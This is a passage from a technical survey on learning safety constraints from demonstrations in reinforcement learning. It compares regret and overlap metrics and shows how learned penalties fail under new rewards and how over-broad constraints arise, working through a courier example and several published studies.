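When the learned set lies inside the true one, as with the corridor-only rule, regret and Hausdorff distance are two views of the same error. Call a reward *unit length* if the squares of all its values add up to 1. Then

$$\max_{\|r\|=1} R(r,\hat{\mathcal F})=d_H(\mathcal F,\hat{\mathcal F}).$$

This follows from a standard fact about the support functions of convex sets. Let $\mu$ be the point of $\mathcal F$ farthest from $\hat{\mathcal F}$, let $\nu$ be the point of $\hat{\mathcal F}$ nearest to $\mu$, and let $d>0$ be the distance between them.

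1. No unit-length reward gives a regret above $d$. Whatever the best safe policy is, some policy in the learned set has an occupancy measure within $d$ of it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their returns under a unit-length reward differ by at most $d$.
2. One unit-length reward gives a regret of at least $d$, namely $r=(\mu-\nu)/d$, which points from $\nu$ towards $\mu$. Because $\hat{\mathcal F}$ is convex and $\nu$ is its nearest point to $\mu$, nothing in $\hat{\mathcal F}$ earns more than $\nu$ does under this reward. But $\mu$ earns exactly $d$ more than $\nu$.

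With the corridor-only rule, the safe policy farthest from the learned set is "always bay", at a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The reward that reveals this gap is −0.71 for the corridor, 0.71 for the bay and 0 for the other two routes. Under this reward, the best safe policy earns 0.71 and the courier earns −0.71, so its regret is 1.41.

The limit on regret is proportional to the length of the reward vector. The second test reward, (6, 2, 9, 4), has length 11.7, so regret under it could be at most about 16.6, and the actual regret was 7. A tester who knows the distance can therefore bound the regret on untried tasks, though the bound may be loose.

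If the learned set also includes policies outside the true set, the excess shows up as negative regret. Under the ward ban, "always yard" is about 1.22 away from the nearest safe policy, an even mix of corridor and bay. With a reward of −0.41 for the corridor and the bay, 0.82 for the yard and 0 for the ward, the courier earns 1.22 more than under any safe policy. The Hausdorff distance drops the sign and keeps only the larger error. The corridor-only rule therefore scores 1.41, worse than the ward ban's 1.22, and a rule that forbids nothing scores the same as the ward ban.

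### Good scores for bad reasons

The easiest way to get a violation rate of zero is to do nothing. A courier that refused every delivery would never break the rule, but its average regret would be 6.67, which is all the reward it could have earned safely. One real example is the waiting controller that Lindner and colleagues used as a fallback.

Agents that do little also appear in published results. In a maze called Wide, Zhang and colleagues tested IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns no explicit constraint. It broke the rule in 0.1% of steps, compared with 3.2% for a planner that had the true map. But it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points, while the planner reached it from 19.

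The highway results of Liu and colleagues show the same pattern. When the constraint was a minimum distance between cars, the GAIL variant that Anwar and colleagues had also tested violated it in 19% of runs, the lowest rate of the four methods, but its average reward before a violation was −17.0. The benchmark's own method, VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints, violated it in 31% of runs and had an average reward of 4.6. Both methods did poorly, but ranking them by violation rate alone would have favoured the GAIL variant despite its much lower reward.

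Average regret and violation rate both depend on which rewards the tester includes. If a tester adds seven rewards under which the corridor is the best route by a wide margin, the average regret of the corridor-only rule falls from 2.33 to 0.7, and the violation rate of the ward ban falls from 1/3 to 1/10, although neither constraint has changed. The largest regret stays at 7. Average regret also depends on the size of the rewards, since multiplying one reward by 100 makes its regret dominate the average. Dividing each regret by the best safe return removes this effect, provided that return is positive and not close to zero.

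Counting only the reward before the first violation can also give misleading scores. In the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, every step away from the goal has a negative reward. An agent that broke the rule on its first step would have accumulated almost no negative reward by then, so it would score better than one that drove safely all the way.

A tester should therefore check the violation rate first and interpret regret only alongside it. If the policy is safe, positive regret measures the reward lost to excessive caution or an incomplete search. Low or negative regret does not count in favour of an unsafe policy, because regret is measured against policies that obey the constraint.

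### What recent studies report

Zhang and colleagues come close to reporting all three measures. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, had an average IoU of 0.71 over four mazes, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE. ICSDICE is an earlier method that learns a constraint from a fixed set of expert and weaker runs, and SMODICE is an imitation method that the team adapted to produce a map of forbidden states. They then gave each learned map to a planner, which looked for the shortest allowed route to the goal, and a controller followed that route.

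They report returns rather than regret, but regret can be estimated by using the planner with the true map as an approximation of the best safe policy. The first number in each cell below is this estimate, the planner's return minus the method's return. The second is the share of steps that violate the constraint.

| Maze | True map | SMODICE | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
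| Obstacle | 0; 1.8% | −11.1; 17.5% | −12.4; 17.4% | −2.6; 4.2% |
| Wide | 0; 3.2% | −12.0; 22.6% | −6.8; 20.0% | −1.7; 8.5% |
| Disk | 0; 0% | −2.1; 18.1% | −1.4; 14.0% | −0.2; 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 0; 6.0% | −22.7; 23.0% | −11.9; 20.9% | −5.9; 9.3% |

Every learned map led to a higher return and more violations than the true map, because the agents cut through forbidden areas, as the courier with the ward penalty did. Ranking by return alone would put Counterfactual KKT last of the three in every maze, although it was the safest. Even the planner with the true map broke the rule in three mazes because the controller sometimes clipped corners, so the other violation rates include some error unrelated to the learned constraint.

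Papadopoulos and Vouros compared their method with others on four simulated tasks and also reported the human demonstrators' results. The humans incurred no cost, so the best safe policy should earn at least as much reward as they did. In a navigation task, the humans averaged a reward of 11.4. An agent trained with no constraint earned 27.5 at a cost of 49, while the new method earned 5.3 at a cost of 34. Relative to the humans, the unconstrained agent has a regret of −16.1 and the new method has a regret of 6.1.

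In a harder task, where a simulated car has to press buttons, VICRL had about half the cost of the new method (35 against 70). The researchers still preferred their own method because VICRL's reward fell to −14.1, while theirs was −3.8. The humans earned a reward of 14.1 with zero cost, so both agents did badly on both measures. In a pushing task, the humans outscored even the unconstrained agent, 7.5 to 1.5. A constraint can't explain that gap, which suggests that training failed.

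Few of these results come from a transfer test in the full sense:

| Study | Violations | Overlap | Task performance | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Share of episodes | Maps for inspection | Reward before first violation | No |
| Peng and Billard | Share of steps | IoU, precision, recall | Not measured | New goals, without numbers |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Cost per episode | No constraint learned | Return | No |
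| Zhang and colleagues | Share or number of steps | IoU | Return, goals reached | No |

Three of the four studies keep the original task reward, so a constraint like the ward ban could do well in them. The mazes vary the starting point, which may lead the agent past different parts of the boundary, but the goal still determines which shortcuts are worth taking.

Peng and Billard learned a rule for avoiding four cups on a table, then gave the robot new starting points and goals. Their pictures show it steering around the cups each time, but they give no violation rate or regret for these runs. In their cylinder experiment, more than half of the space that the learned rule forbade was safe. If the same were true around the cups, the robot could not reach a goal placed in that safe but forbidden space, and pictures of it reaching other goals would not reveal this.

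## Penalties that hold only beside the reward they were learned with

The courier with the ward penalty takes the right route only as long as the penalty outweighs the ward's value. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) showed how to learn a constraint as such a penalty. Their method matched or beat more elaborate ones on the original tasks. Problems arise when a tester adds the learned penalty to a new reward.

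### Folding the multiplier into the cost

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning nests three searches. The outermost looks for a cost function, the next for the multiplier, and the innermost for a policy:

$$\max_c\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_\pi\;\big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big]$$

The bracket measures how far the demonstrator is ahead of the trained policy under the combined reward $r-\lambda c$. Cost and multiplier appear in it only as a product, so Hugessen and colleagues search for the product directly. With $k=\lambda c$, the problem becomes

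$$\max_k\;\min_\pi\;\big[J_{r-k}(\pi_E)-J_{r-k}(\pi)\big].$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner already knows part of the reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it inverse reward correction, because the learner corrects the known reward until it explains the demonstrations.

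The two problems have the same solution value if multiplying any candidate cost function by a non-negative number gives another candidate. This is because every pair of a cost $c$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to the candidate $\lambda c$, and every candidate corresponds to a pair with a multiplier of 1. A network with unbounded outputs meets this condition, but one whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, like that of Anwar and colleagues, does not.

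Folding removes one level of the search, so the learner no longer has to solve a constrained problem each time it revises the cost. The learner can also use any existing inverse reinforcement learning technique, including those that work from a fixed set of recordings. For each environment, Hugessen and colleagues adjusted only the cost network's learning rate.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on the five simulated robots in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five runs per robot, and compared it with the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method. The plain form of the new method broke the constraints less often. A form with three aids to stable training also earned more reward before the first violation, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that folding is better in every case, because the two methods used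 different algorithms to train their policies.

The simpler method, learning a penalty, also has the better theoretical bound. Yue and colleagues bound the number of samples each learner needs to recover, to a given accuracy, the whole set of functions that explain the demonstrations. The bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for penalties and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for costs, a difference of a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, since a separate constraint has to forbid exactly those. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a cost must take more samples, but the penalty learner did converge faster in their experiments.

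### Two paths to a goal

Yue and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two paths. In training, the path through an unsafe state earns 2 and the safe path earns 1. The demonstrator takes the safe path, so the penalty on the unsafe state must be greater than 1 to explain this choice. They write the penalty as $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small margin. The table uses $\beta=0.2$, so the penalty is 1.2.

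| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward alone | 2 | 1 | Unsafe path |
| Training reward with penalty | 0.8 | 1 | Safe path |
| New reward with penalty | 1 | 0.8 | Unsafe path |
| New reward with a ban on the unsafe state | Not available | 0.8 | Safe path |

In the new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.2 and the safe path 0.8. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.4, which exceeds the penalty. A large enough increase in the unsafe path's reward would have had the same effect by itself. If the safe path still earned 1, the agent would be indifferent between the paths when the unsafe one earned 2.2, and would take the unsafe one at any higher reward.

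A penalty works as long as it is larger than the difference in reward between the best unsafe path and the best safe one. The demonstrations show only that it was large enough under the training reward.

In a larger version of the example, the agent crosses a grid of ten cells to a goal worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.7. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell is enough to explain the demonstrator's detour. At the cell where the two routes split, the shortcut through the forbidden cell is worth 0.7 × 7 − 3 = 1.9 and the detour 2.4. Yue and colleagues then raised the goal's reward to 20 and made some moves random, which changed these values to 6.8 and 4.0, so the agent took the shortcut. It would have done so even without the random moves, because the detour would have been worth only 4.8. In this grid, the penalty has to be at least about a quarter of the goal's reward, so a penalty of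 3 fails once the goal is worth more than about 12.

A hard constraint has no such limit. Yue and colleagues state in Lemma 5.2 that a learned hard constraint still blocks every forbidden action that would have earned more than the demonstrator's in training and would also earn more than the best safe actions in the new task. The learned cost of such an action must be above zero to explain why the demonstrator passed up the extra reward, and a hard constraint bans any action with a positive cost. The lemma does not cover forbidden actions that offered no extra reward in training, such as the courier's trip through the yard.

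Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a penalty fails. In training, the penalty gives the demonstrator's action a higher long-run value than the forbidden one. The new task changes the value of every action. If the forbidden action gains enough to overtake all the others, the new policy takes it. The gain can come from the new reward, from new dynamics, or from the agent's different behaviour later in the run.

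### The experiments with new rewards

Yue and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in four gridworlds of 7 by 7 cells. The agent earned a reward only at the goal, which was worth 1 in training and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the tests. The new policies entered forbidden cells with the learned penalties, but with the learned costs, violations fell towards zero and the return approached that of an expert trained with the true constraint.

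The share of random moves changed along with the reward, rising from 5% to 10%. This alters the value of every route and the risk of passing close to a forbidden cell, so these four results cannot show how much of the failure was due to the reward.

A smaller experiment does separate the two. In the first gridworld, now with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed and raised only the goal's reward, from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The learned penalty kept the agent safe up to 1.4 but not at 1.6 or above, while the learned cost kept it safe at all six values. A 60% rise was enough to make the penalty fail, and the gridworld tests had raised the reward by 100% to 1,400%.

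The same comparison on a simulated two-legged robot is harder to interpret because the test multiplied the reward by only 1.1 and also added noise to the robot's observations. The robot with the penalty broke the constraint in the test, although in training it had learned to avoid violations sooner than the other robot. The larger reward could explain this if the penalty had almost no margin, but so could the noise.

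### When no shared penalty exists

A larger penalty would have worked in these examples, but Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems no penalty works. Their example has one state and two actions, A and B, and the agent may take each action at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each action with probability one half.

If a learner applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to a demonstrator who mixes the two actions to satisfy the constraint, the learned reward must value both actions equally, since otherwise the mixture would not be optimal. Always taking A is then also optimal under that reward, but it breaks the constraint. This is the paper's Proposition 1. More generally, a problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas in a constrained problem every optimal policy may have to randomise.

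Proposition 2 concerns a penalty shared between tasks whose rewards the learner knows. Suppose the first reward is 1 for both actions, and the second is 0 for A and 1 for B. The best safe policy for both is the same even mixture of A and B. A penalty can make that mixture optimal without a constraint only if it leaves the two actions with equal value. The first reward requires equal penalties on A and B, while the second requires B's penalty to be larger by 1. No single penalty can meet both requirements, even though the two tasks have the same constraint.

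Lindner and colleagues also tried learned penalties in a driving simulator, where violations became much more frequent under a new reward. They suggest the penalty was probably no longer the right size.

### Making the penalty very large

Both of Lindner and colleagues' proofs use soft constraints. For a hard constraint, a designer can reply that the penalty should be enormous. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that this works for systems without randomness if every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within a bounded time. Under that condition, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes every optimal policy both safe and as good as the best safe policy.

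How large the penalty must be depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Any positive penalty was enough when the reward was 1 for resting exactly at the target position and 0 otherwise. The penalty had to be 111 when the satellite received a reward of 1 anywhere near that position, whatever its speed, and 136 when the reward decreased with speed and thrust. A penalty of 1 would therefore have been enough with the first reward but far too small with the other two, although the physics and the forbidden states were the same each time.

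A designer who knows the range of all future rewards can set the penalty in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that stays in an unsafe state once it gets there and loses $C$ at every step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. Until then the agent earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step, while an agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. Comparing the two totals gives the condition

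$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $H=20$, the penalty must be above 7.2. If rewards can reach 10, it must be above 72. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar bound for environments with random moves, based on the range of rewards, how long an episode can last, and how much the agent's choices affect whether the episode ends safely. In practice, their agent estimates the penalty as it learns each task instead of carrying one over from an earlier task.

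Very large penalties also make training harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning in a small grid with a lava cell. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make the training signal noisier and the resulting policy too cautious. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) recommends choosing the penalty's weight based on the scale of the reward.

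A learned penalty is also rarely zero everywhere outside the forbidden region. If the learner assigns a penalty of 1.2 to an unsafe state and, by mistake, 0.02 to a safe one, multiplying everything by 100 gives 120 and 2. In a task with rewards around 1, the penalty of 2 rules out the safe state too, so the scaling reduces violations but increases regret.

### Solving for the multiplier again

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the function they learn is the same as a separately learned cost, up to a constant factor. If so, a tester can take it out of the reward, use it as the cost in a constrained problem, and let the training algorithm find a new multiplier for each new reward. The penalty would then transfer as well as a separately learned cost, even though it was learned as part of the reward.

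This works in the two-path example. The penalty of 1.2 becomes a cost of 1.2 with a threshold of zero. Under the new reward, the unsafe path is ahead by 1.4, so the algorithm raises the multiplier until it exceeds 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17, and the agent returns to the safe path. If the gap were 100, the multiplier would rise further. The failure in the example therefore comes from reusing the old multiplier, not from the simpler method of learning.

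Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. They argue that a fixed weight sets a trade-off between task and constraint, and that a weight that suits one task may fail on another, whereas a threshold directly specifies what the result must satisfy. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a fixed weight that met this requirement took seven training runs, while a method that adjusts the multiplier during training can meet it in one.

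The reply holds only if the learned function behaves like a cost. An unrestricted correction may add reward in some states and subtract it in others. Used as a cost, it would be negative in the states where it adds reward, and the agent could visit them to offset a violation elsewhere. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk with a network design that shrinks negative outputs and a training term that keeps the cost near zero in states the demonstrator visited.

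The tester also needs a threshold, which was lost when the learner combined the cost and the multiplier. For a hard constraint, the threshold is zero. For a soft constraint, a natural choice is the demonstrator's own cost under the learned function, because a demonstrator limited by the constraint will have incurred as much cost as the threshold allowed.

In Lindner and colleagues' two-action example, the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the learner can explain the demonstrator's even mixture by a penalty of 1 on B. If B's reward rises to 5 and the penalty stays the same, the agent always takes B. If the penalty is instead treated as a cost, with the demonstrator's average of 0.5 as the threshold, the agent takes B half the time, which is correct. But if the new reward favours A, the agent always takes A and breaks the other limit. That limit didn't affect the demonstrator's choices in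 training, so the learned function doesn't include it, and changing the multiplier can't recover it.

Neither study tested this reply. Hugessen and colleagues ran their method only on the original tasks, and Yue and colleagues added the learned penalties to the new rewards unchanged. Comparing the unchanged penalty, the same function with a new multiplier, and a separately learned cost would show how much of the failure comes from the size of the penalty.

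### Why soft constraints narrow the gap

Under a soft constraint, the size of the cost matters, not just whether it is above zero. This makes it impossible to choose the right penalty. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time, but the agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, safe and unsafe policies tie, as they did for the agent that starts on the left or the right.

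One kind of penalty avoids this by applying only to the cost above the threshold. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the penalty factor is large enough compared with the constrained problem's multiplier. The tester still needs a separate cost and threshold, and has to check the factor again whenever a new reward changes the multiplier.

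Learned costs also lose part of their advantage. They no longer guarantee in general that an agent avoids the shared forbidden actions, because the agent can keep its cost below a positive threshold by taking a forbidden action rarely or late. Yue and colleagues recover the guarantee only if the dynamics stay the same and the demonstrator's old policy is still optimal in the new task. A transfer test usually fails the second condition, because the reward is changed to make the old policy suboptimal.

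Their example is a shortcut whose true cost is 1, under a limit of 0.8. (These figures leave out the discount, which multiplies all of them equally.) The learner settles on a cost of 0.85, which is too low but still enough to rule out the shortcut. In the new environment, the agent's attempt to enter the forbidden cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The learned cost of trying falls to 0.765, so the learned constraint allows the shortcut even though its true cost, 0.9, is still over the limit. Under a hard constraint, this underestimate would have made no difference.

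This example keeps the reward and changes the dynamics, but an agent that can randomise can violate the true constraint without that change. The learned cost of 0.85 lets it take the shortcut in 94% of its runs and still meet the limit on average, but the true cost allows only 80%.

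## Constraints that forbid too much, and what several training tasks add

A penalty that is too small lets an agent break the rules under a new reward. A constraint that is too broad keeps the agent safe but makes it do the new task badly. The courier's corridor-only rule was harmless on the old deliveries, but it made the courier lose 7 of a possible 9 in reward once the bay became the best route.

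### What one task leaves open

Kim and colleagues explain how the bonus for randomness often used in training can make a learned constraint too broad. With this bonus, the trained policy visits every reachable state at least occasionally. Forbidding a state raises that policy's cost, which the learning objective rewards, and does not change the demonstrator's cost if the demonstrator never went there. The objective therefore favors forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit, including states that were merely useless for the task.

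Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard of evidence. They prove that if an alternative to an optimal demonstrator's behaviour would have earned more, counting the best safe reward available afterwards, it must break the constraint at some step. An alternative that would have earned less may or may not break the constraint.

By this standard, the courier's deliveries through the corridor, worth 7, are evidence that the ward, worth 10, is forbidden. They are not evidence about the bay or the yard, worth 3 and 2, because the demonstrator would skip both with or without a rule. The learner therefore has to guess. If it forbids both, it loses the use of the bay, and if it allows both, it may send the courier into the yard.

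The proof also doesn't show which step of the higher-reward alternative breaks the rule. Zhang and colleagues train their network to raise the average cost along the whole simulated stretch, so it can wrongly mark safe states that are next to forbidden ones.

### Harmless cells marked as obstacles

Tests of MOCI, an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, show how this guess can go wrong. They tested it on a grid with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and impassable water. One kind of demonstrator preferred grass and the other rocks, but both travelled from the top left corner to the bottom right. MOCI received ten trajectories from each kind, shuffled and unlabelled. In the 6 by 6 grid that the researchers illustrate, it correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither kind had visited, including one at the top right. The learned rule would make a new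 task with its goal in that cell impossible.

The reason lies in how MOCI scores a ban. For a single group of demonstrators, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ that avoids the forbidden set $C$ is

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all trajectories that avoid $C$. Banning an unvisited cell leaves the numerator unchanged for every demonstration and shrinks the denominator. If the model had expected a share $p$ of all trips to pass through the cell, the log-likelihood of each demonstration rises by $-\ln(1-p)$. This is never negative, so likelihood alone never counts against banning an unvisited cell. MOCI stops adding bans only when the best remaining one improves the average log-likelihood by no more than a chosen threshold.

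The threshold determines how many trips through a cell the model must expect before the cell's absence from the demonstrations counts as suspicious. The last column below gives the probability that 20 independent demonstrations all miss a harmless cell exactly at that limit, assuming the model predicts the demonstrators correctly.

| Threshold | Smallest share of expected trips | Chance that 20 demonstrations miss the cell |
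|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 86% | Practically zero |

Shah and colleagues tried these four thresholds on a 5 by 5 grid, and the highest one wrongly banned the fewest cells. But at that threshold, a real obstacle goes unmarked unless nearly every trip would otherwise have crossed it. More demonstrations also reduced the false bans. With 20 demonstrations, enlarging the grid from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 slightly raised the share of harmless cells banned.

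Over 50 sets of demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.05, MOCI had an average recall of 0.955 and a precision of 0.869, so about 13% of the cells it banned were harmless. The false positive rate, the share of all harmless cells that it banned, was lower, at 2.1%, because the harmless cells include the many that the demonstrators visited, which MOCI never considers banning.

Using two kinds of demonstrator did little to solve the problem. They preferred different terrain but had the same destination, so neither had a reason to visit the top right corner.

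### One constraint and several tasks

A second task can show whether routes are allowed when the first task doesn't. Suppose the demonstrator makes another delivery, for which the ward, corridor, bay and yard are worth 1, 3, 4 and 8, and goes through the bay. This shows that the bay is allowed and that the yard is forbidden, since the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen the yard's 8 over the bay's 4. Together, the two deliveries show whether each of the four routes is allowed.

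Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a game. One player chooses a single constraint $c$ for all $K$ tasks. Opposing it is one policy player per task, who tries to earn as much as possible under that constraint:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_E^k)-J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\Big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the known reward of task $k$, and $\pi_E^k$ is its demonstrator's policy. Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda_k$, so Lindner and colleagues' proof that a shared penalty may not exist doesn't apply. The algorithm works as follows:

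1. Keep only the candidate constraints that every demonstrator satisfies on average.
2. For each task, train a policy under the current constraint.
3. Add up the costs of the trained policies from all tasks and rounds, and subtract the demonstrators' costs. Choose the candidate that makes this difference largest, apart from a term that keeps the choice stable from round to round.
4. Return to step 2. At the end, select the constraint that does best on validation data.

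A ban on a useful cell is now harder to keep. If even one demonstrator crosses the cell, the ban adds to that demonstrator's cost, and step 1 may remove the ban from the candidates.

### A maze with ten goals

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal cell in the rightmost column, and the robot started from one of two points. To draw the learned rule as a map of 10 by 10 cells, the researchers averaged the network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and counted the cell as forbidden if the average exceeded 0.5.

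They compared a rule learned from one task with a rule learned from all ten together. They also learned ten separate rules and combined them, by taking either the average or the maximum. Counting the cells in Kim and colleagues' maps gives these results:

| Rule | Cells forbidden | Harmless cells among them | Goal cells forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True walls | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned from one task | 51 | 15 | 7 of 10 |
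| Average of ten separate rules | 52 | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum of ten separate rules | 69 | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| Learned from ten tasks together | 36 | 0 | 0 |

All the learned rules include every true wall, so recall is perfect and the rules differ only in how much else they forbid. The rule learned from one task would keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching most of the goals.

The two combined rules, the average and the maximum, used the same demonstrations from all ten tasks, so having that data was not enough by itself. The maximum forbids a cell if any of the ten rules does, so it includes every rule's false walls. The minimum would be a more natural choice, because it forbids a cell only if all ten rules do, and one safe visit is enough to show that a cell is allowed. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the minimum.

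After one round of learning, the trained policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations on all ten tasks. Those same tasks supplied the demonstrations, so this did not test transfer. The map is better evidence that the rule would transfer, because a map without false walls leaves every open cell available as a new goal.

Restricting the candidate constraints can sometimes replace the extra tasks. In two experiments with a single task, Kim and colleagues required the rule to be linear and to depend only on the robot's speed or only on its position. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for a speed limit of 0.75 and 0.000 for a straight boundary. The demonstrator earned more reward by moving faster, so it ran close to the limit, and the learner could infer the limit from its speed. A linear rule also can't forbid scattered cells just because nobody visited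 them. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraints, but the trained policies earned more reward than the demonstrator and were just as safe.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give two answers, the first of which concerns exact recovery. If the demonstrators are optimal and the constraint limits each of them, the learner can determine the cost function, up to scale, from as many distinct policies as there are state-action pairs. A 10 by 10 grid with five actions would need 500 policies. None of them may be a mixture of the others, and each must give every available action some probability. A hard constraint rules out some actions completely, so no demonstrator under one can meet this last condition.

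The second answer drops exact recovery, which Kim and colleagues consider too strong a goal. They assume that training tasks and future tasks come from the same distribution, and that there are finitely many candidate constraints, including the true one. With enough tasks and rounds, the learned constraint then probably leads to policies that, on average over future tasks, are nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the guarantee doesn't cover a reward that a tester chooses from outside the distribution, and the average can be good even when the result on a rare task is bad.

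The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. The one delivery through the bay settled both open questions, while a hundred more through the corridor under the old reward would add nothing. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) criticises existing methods for using whatever demonstrations they receive, since these may reveal little about the constraint. Its algorithm generates demonstrations chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

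Even with many tasks, the learned forbidden region may be larger than the one the demonstrator meant to avoid. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, applied Kim and colleagues' method to a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned region covered roughly the obstacle plus the positions and headings from which the car could no longer avoid hitting it. This extra area was larger for a car that turned and braked poorly.

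The extra area does no harm when only the reward changes. No safe policy enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so forbidding those states rules none out. A comparison of forbidden states would count the area as an error, although the two feasible sets are identical and regret is zero. If the same rule is applied to a more agile car, however, the car has to avoid states from which it could have escaped. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that are forbidden under all of them.

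### Building the feasible set from safe demonstrations

Kim and colleagues need to know the reward for each training task. CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), the method of Lindner and colleagues, needs only safe demonstrations and a list of *features*, numbers that describe each state and action. One feature might be 1 when a car is speeding and 0 otherwise. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of these numbers over an average run:

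$$f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With $d$ features, each policy becomes a point in $d$ dimensions. If the features simply record which state-action pair the agent is in, the point is the policy's occupancy measure. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the feature expectations of every demonstrated policy, or estimate them from recorded runs.
2. Form the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A policy belongs to the learned feasible set $\hat{\mathcal F}$ if its point is a weighted average of the demonstrators' points.
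3. Describe each face of the hull by a linear inequality $a\cdot f(\pi)\le b$. Each inequality becomes a constraint with cost function $a\cdot f(s,a)$ and threshold $b$.
4. For each new reward, solve a new constrained problem with these costs and thresholds.

In practice, Lindner and colleagues add one demonstration at a time, always the one farthest from the current hull, and stop when the remaining ones are close to it. The resulting hull has fewer faces, which makes the new problem easier to solve.

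In the courier example, with one feature per route, a single demonstrator who uses the corridor gives a hull that is a single point, which is the corridor-only rule. Adding a second demonstrator who uses the bay extends the hull to the segment between "always corridor" and "always bay". This segment is exactly the true feasible set, and the learner finds it without knowing either demonstrator's reward.

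### Why the hull is safe, and why it cannot safely be larger

The hull is safe because any mixture of safe policies is safe. The demonstrators must be safe, but they needn't be good at their tasks. Each cost must be a weighted sum of the features. When the learner estimates the feature expectations from a finite number of runs, the true cost may slightly exceed its threshold.

No larger set has the same guarantee, because the faces of the hull could be the true constraints. These constraints would forbid every policy outside the hull. All the demonstrators would be safe, and they would also be optimal if their rewards were zero everywhere. A learner that does not know the rewards can't rule this possibility out, because it fits the demonstrations perfectly.

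The hull thus excludes policies without evidence that they are dangerous. Lindner and colleagues can prove that certain policies are unsafe if the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards distinguish between at least some of the demonstrations. Suppose the only feature is speeding, and one optimal driver speeds in 0% of steps and another in 20%. The second driver must have gained from speeding, and with a linear reward, would have gained more by speeding more. Since the driver stopped at 20%, anything above that must break the constraint. Whether other policies are safe can remain unknown. For example, the courier's two demonstrators do not prove that the ward is forbidden if the learner doesn't know how much reward it offered them.

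Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour cannot really generalise, and may do extremely badly on a new task. Their own method can allow behaviour that no demonstrator has shown, but its guarantee fails if the set of candidate constraints is unsuitable. CoCoRL stays safe without such a set, but loses reward as a result.

### When the regret goes to zero

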